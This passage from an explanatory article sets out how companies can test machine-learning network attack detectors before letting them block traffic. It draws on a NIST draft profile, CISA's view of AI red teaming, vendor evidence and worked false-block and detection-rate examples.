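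| ID.RA-07 | 1 | Review and log changes to the model, training data and settings | Which changes need a new test |
| DE.AE-06 | 2 | Share the AI's findings with their context and confidence scores | Whether the scores are calibrated |
| RS.MA-05 | 2 | Define triggers for rolling back an AI component | The triggers, and which version to restore |
| RC.RP-05 | 3 | Before resuming normal operation, check a restored AI defence for tampering and confirm that it performs as expected | The expected detection and false positive rates |

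The maturity entry comes closest to addressing the decision about first deployment, but it is the vaguest entry. Its only example of readiness is a link to a Google Cloud blog post about one of the company's own products, and a vendor's announcement is poor evidence that a detector is ready to block traffic.

In the Defend column, Megas and colleagues say only that standard practices apply to change control. Their useful advice is in a general column beside it, where they recommend version control for hardware, software, settings and training data. Under Secure, they warn that it can be impossible to predict the effect of a change to a model without making the change and testing the result. That is a strong argument for a new test after each significant change, but in this entry they ask only for a review and a log. A log might help staff trace a rise in false blocks to a new threshold, but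 only after users have lost their connections.

A separate entry, GV.OC-05, recommends human checks and confidence thresholds that indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on. Neither entry recommends comparing confidence scores with actual outcomes, so a company could follow both and still block traffic on badly calibrated scores.

The return-to-service entry is much more concrete. It requires a check of the false positive rate before the company declares the system back to normal. Oddly, the draft is more specific about restoring a detector after an incident than about first allowing it to act. A company can apply the same check to both. It will need the original gate results in either case, because without them nobody knows what performance to expect.

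Restoring an old version doesn't always solve the problem. If an attacker began corrupting the training data three weeks ago, last week's saved model may be corrupted too. Megas and colleagues therefore recommend testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning and drift before using them.

### Gates without numbers

In the draft's guidance on secure software development (PR.PS-06), Megas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests and "evaluation gates", and advise companies to block deployment if safety or quality drops. This check is useful for updates but weak as a first test, because it compares a detector with its own earlier performance. A detector that has always wrongly blocked too much traffic would pass if its error rate stayed the same.

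None of the draft's six tables contains a numerical pass mark, such as a maximum false positive rate, a minimum detection rate or a number of evasion attempts that a detector should withstand.

NIST has good reason not to set one limit for everyone. The draft covers AI in general, including systems that forecast restaurant demand and balance loads on power grids, and even network detectors need different limits. But NIST could still ask each company to write down its own limits before testing.

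The draft is more helpful on what to measure. Megas and colleagues point out that if false positives matter more than missed attacks, a company should give more weight to precision than to recall (another name for the detection rate), and that an F1 score can hide the difference between the two. They also suggest tracking how often people override the AI, but a fall in overrides from 10 to 2 percent could mean either that the detector has improved or that analysts have stopped checking. Planting errors in the queue, as in the approval trials, can show which explanation is right.

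The draft also gives two kinds of advice about automation that are hard to combine. The Thwart column recommends automated blocking and isolation because attacks that use AI can be fast. The Defend column repeatedly calls for human review, and PR.IR-01 recommends that either a person's approval or a policy-based check control any network change an AI system initiates. A company could satisfy both by automating only narrow actions, but the draft doesn't specify which ones.

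Under GV.RR-02, a high-priority entry, companies should assign responsibility for AI-driven actions such as automated blocking. In practice, that should mean naming a person on each shift who has the authority and access to turn blocking off.

The other, ID.AM-02, covers software inventories. Megas and colleagues note that vendors increasingly embed AI in existing systems, which makes the inventory harder to keep current. A firewall bought five years ago might therefore gain a machine-learning blocker through a routine update, and a company that tests only new purchases would not test it.

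The draft gives the example of an attacker who works out how to set off a detector's alarm while the network runs normally, then does so repeatedly. A detector that learns from daily activity may come to treat the behaviour as a false alarm and stop reporting it. Megas and colleagues suggest either not training the model on live activity or validating the data first. The buyer of a product that learns continuously can test for this weakness by repeating one harmless imitation of an attack for several weeks and checking whether the alerts stop.

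### An unfinished draft

NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026. In December, ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025) reported that a fuller version, the initial public draft, would follow early in 2026. NIST held a workshop in January and three online working sessions in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarised the January workshop to inform the next draft.

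As of November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" on the page, though the draft keeps its original title.

Megas and colleagues warn that IR 8596 may change significantly before it is final. A vendor that advertises a product as compliant with it is claiming to follow voluntary advice in an unfinished document. The claim doesn't mean the product passed a test, because the document doesn't contain one.

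NIST is also developing control overlays for AI systems, known as COSAiS. An overlay selects and adapts security controls from NIST's main catalogue for a particular use. One planned overlay is for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, which would include a model that scores network traffic. Another covers AI agents. Megas and colleagues describe the overlays as more focused on implementation than their own draft, so they could give a company more precise instructions for protecting a model and its settings. But a well-protected model can still block the wrong traffic, so the company would also have to measure false blocks.

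### Whether ordinary software testing is enough

Writing for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), where they work on AI policy, Spring and Bawa argue in *AI Red Teaming* that AI doesn't need a separate kind of testing. Software engineers have spent more than four decades developing methods to check that programs work and suit their purpose, and they argue that AI testing should be part of that practice, with some changes to the tools.

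They answer three claims about why AI is different. They answer the first, that AI creates new safety risks, by pointing out that ordinary software has also killed people. In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The fault was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order. Such faults are often unpredictable and hard to reproduce.

Spring and Bawa also dispute the claim that only AI has to cope with unfamiliar situations. They say that automatic braking software must deal with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians, and that its designers choose a safety margin based on how much harm losing control would do.

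Conventional software can be unpredictable too, though people often describe AI as uniquely so. Spring and Bawa point to a 2021 flaw in the NGINX web server, where changing one or a few bytes of network input could give an attacker total control of the machine.

Fallon and Shimeall are less confident that the usual testing methods work for AI, and they describe three difficulties. Testers can't list every requirement or try every case, and human intuition is a poor guide to which cases will fail. The parts of an AI system may behave differently together than they do separately. The system can also keep learning after a company installs it, while its surroundings change.

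Spring and Bawa have the better argument about how to organise the work. CrowdStrike's failure came from a missing input and Cloudflare's from an oversized file, and ordinary software tests could have caught both. A company that already has a release process with sign-offs, staged rollouts and fault tracking should put its detector through that process rather than build a second one.

Spring and Bawa's argument is weaker on measurement. A tester of braking software can state what the car should do when a pedestrian steps into the road. Nobody can write a complete rule for telling attacks from legitimate traffic, which is largely why learned models are used, so testers have to estimate error rates from samples. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, which establishes that no general method can determine the non-trivial properties of every program in advance. The theorem limits what anyone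 can prove about software, but it doesn't help a company estimate how many legitimate connections a detector will cut off.

CISA does some testing itself. Spring and Bawa list penetration tests, vulnerability scans and configuration tests among the services it offers federal and other organisations, and say it has begun to receive requests to test large language models. None of these services measures how often a detector wrongly blocks a company's own traffic.

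Spring and Bawa also define AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party, which excludes tests of a product by the vendor's own staff. Many vendors use the term more loosely, so a buyer should ask who employed the testers.

### Testing a product that the buyer cannot open

Most buyers can't inspect a commercial detector's model or training data, but they can send it traffic and record what it does. Fallon and Shimeall suggest assessing such a product at three points. Their method is qualitative, and they state that it doesn't measure how well a product detects a given event or resists a set of attacks. A buyer can add those measurements at each point.

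| Assessment point | State of the product | What Fallon and Shimeall want to learn | Measurements the buyer can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the box | Newly installed, with no local training or configuration | Its main functions and the outputs it can produce | Detections and false blocks on a fixed set of recorded traffic |
| Trained | Trained for the buyer's organisation | Where it works, and any gaps in its configuration | The same recording again, then traffic from later weeks |
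| Configured | Trained and adjusted to the buyer's needs | How it fits the company's work and what value it adds | Every gate, including the evasion and response tests |

At each point, they recommend reading the documentation first, then running the product in a trial environment as close as possible to the real one.

Using the same recording three times shows where a problem comes from. Suppose a company tests a product on 200 separate attacks and a day of ordinary traffic, with these invented results:

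| Assessment point | Attacks blocked | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the box | 168 (84%) | 410 |
| Trained | 172 (86%) | 120 |
| Configured | 150 (75%) | 60 |

The blocking gate requires 80 percent detection and at most 89 false blocks a day. The trained version meets only the detection requirement, and the configured version meets only the false-block limit. If the company had tested only the final version, it might have blamed the model. The comparison shows that local training helped and that the configuration lost at least 22 attacks that the trained version had blocked. The team can examine those attacks to find which exclusion or threshold let them through, and should then run the gate on a different recording.

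Fallon and Shimeall also ask buyers to list the tools they already own that do the same job, because a product with a good detection rate can add little to them. Suppose the company's existing defences stop 140 of the 200 attacks, the configured product stops 150, and the two together stop 158. The new product adds 18 attacks, or 9 percent of the total, and the company should weigh its false blocks against that figure instead of the 75 percent the product stops on its own.

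Fallon and Shimeall point out that if the vendor hosts the model in its own cloud, the buyer's data will cross the network boundary whenever the model processes it or trains on it. The vendor may also be able to see the test attacks and use them to improve the product, so the buyer should hold some attacks back for the final gate.

The buyer should also read the licence before starting. Megas and colleagues recommend reviewing a supplier's terms for conditions on AI and data. For a detector, the important conditions are those on running evasion tests and sharing the results.

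### Reading an independent test

How much an outside laboratory's result supports automatic blocking depends on what the laboratory tested.

A laboratory's result can be accurate but rest on too few harmless samples to justify letting a product block traffic. If a laboratory reports no false alarms on 1,000 legitimate connections, the rule of three supports a false positive rate of at most 1 in 333. On the invented network, that limit would allow about 30,000 false blocks a day.

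The buyer should also check whether the laboratory tested the product with blocking turned on. A product that raised an alert for every attack may have blocked only some of them, because vendors often set a higher threshold for blocking. A score that counts any alert as a success is evidence for letting the product escalate traffic, but not for letting it block or quarantine traffic.

If the laboratory ran the same prepared attacks against every product, it hasn't tested adaptive evasion. A report on an adaptive test should state what access the testers had, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, as in the company's own evasion tests. If it doesn't, the buyer should assume the laboratory used prepared attacks.

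Finally, a laboratory's result applies only to the product version and settings it tested. Vendors sometimes turn on features for a test that would cause too many false alarms in normal use. The buyer can ask for the tested settings and use them in its own trial. If they cause too many false blocks there, the buyer will need different settings, and the laboratory's detection rate won't apply to them.

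### Evidence to ask a vendor for

Megas and colleagues recommend that companies require vendors to disclose the scope of their models and data, as well as the support they offer during incidents. They also recommend an AI software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. A company that plans to let a detector block traffic needs more than this information.

| Evidence | What the buyer can learn from it |
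|---|---|
| The model version, threshold and settings used in each test | Whether the result applies to the product on sale |
| The counts behind every percentage, and who labelled the cases | Whether the sample was large enough for the blocking limit |
| A full evasion report, including the testers' access and number of tries | How strong an attacker the product withstood |
| The sources and dates of the training data | Whether the model has learned from traffic like the buyer's |
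| A list of components and outside AI services | Who else can change the product's behaviour |
| Advance notice of changes, and the option to keep an old version | Whether the buyer can re-test before an update takes effect |
| A record of the inputs, score and action for each block | Why a false block happened |

Megas and colleagues note that many defence tools send data to AI models run by other companies. If one of those companies replaces its model, the detector may behave differently even though its vendor has changed nothing, so the contract should also require notice of these changes.

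A vendor may have good reasons to refuse some requests. Detailed evasion reports could help attackers, and training data may include other customers' traffic. The vendor could instead show the report to a few of the buyer's staff under a confidentiality agreement, or let an outside specialist read it and answer the buyer's questions. If the vendor won't provide even the counts behind its percentages, the buyer should give those percentages very little weight. The agreement rates and precision figures in vendors' announcements can depend heavily on what the company counted.

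The draft's priorities are a poor guide to what to do first. Under Defend, Megas and colleagues give continuous monitoring of suppliers' models a priority of 1, but due diligence and adversarial testing before adoption only a 3. That order is reasonable for a product that only advises analysts, because a person can catch its early mistakes. For a product that blocks traffic automatically, testing before adoption should come first.

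### When vendors test themselves

A vendor knows its product best and can give testers the model, the training data and unlimited attempts, so it is often the only party able to run a full-knowledge evasion test. But it also has a financial interest in the product passing.

The results can mislead even if the testers are honest, because the vendor might publish only the best one. Suppose a weak product has a 20 percent chance of passing any one laboratory's test by luck. If the vendor pays five laboratories for separate tests, the product has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one, and the vendor can advertise that result. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of every outside test in the past two years, including any the vendor did not publish.

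A few arrangements make a vendor's own tests more credible without requiring the vendor to hand over its model. The vendor can agree the pass mark and sample size with the buyer before testing starts. The buyer can supply some of the attacks and keep them secret until the day of the test. An outside specialist can watch the test and check the raw results.

Buyers have conflicts of interest too. The manager who chose the product and promised savings has a reason to want it to pass, and may dismiss false blocks as exceptions. The people who run the tests should report to someone else, and that person should approve any exceptions in writing.

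A small company may not be able to afford any of this alone. Ten customers of the same vendor could share the cost of 30 evasion campaigns against one version of the product, using the same settings. Each would still have to test for false blocks on its own traffic, but that test is the cheapest because it needs only shadow mode and some of the analysts' time.
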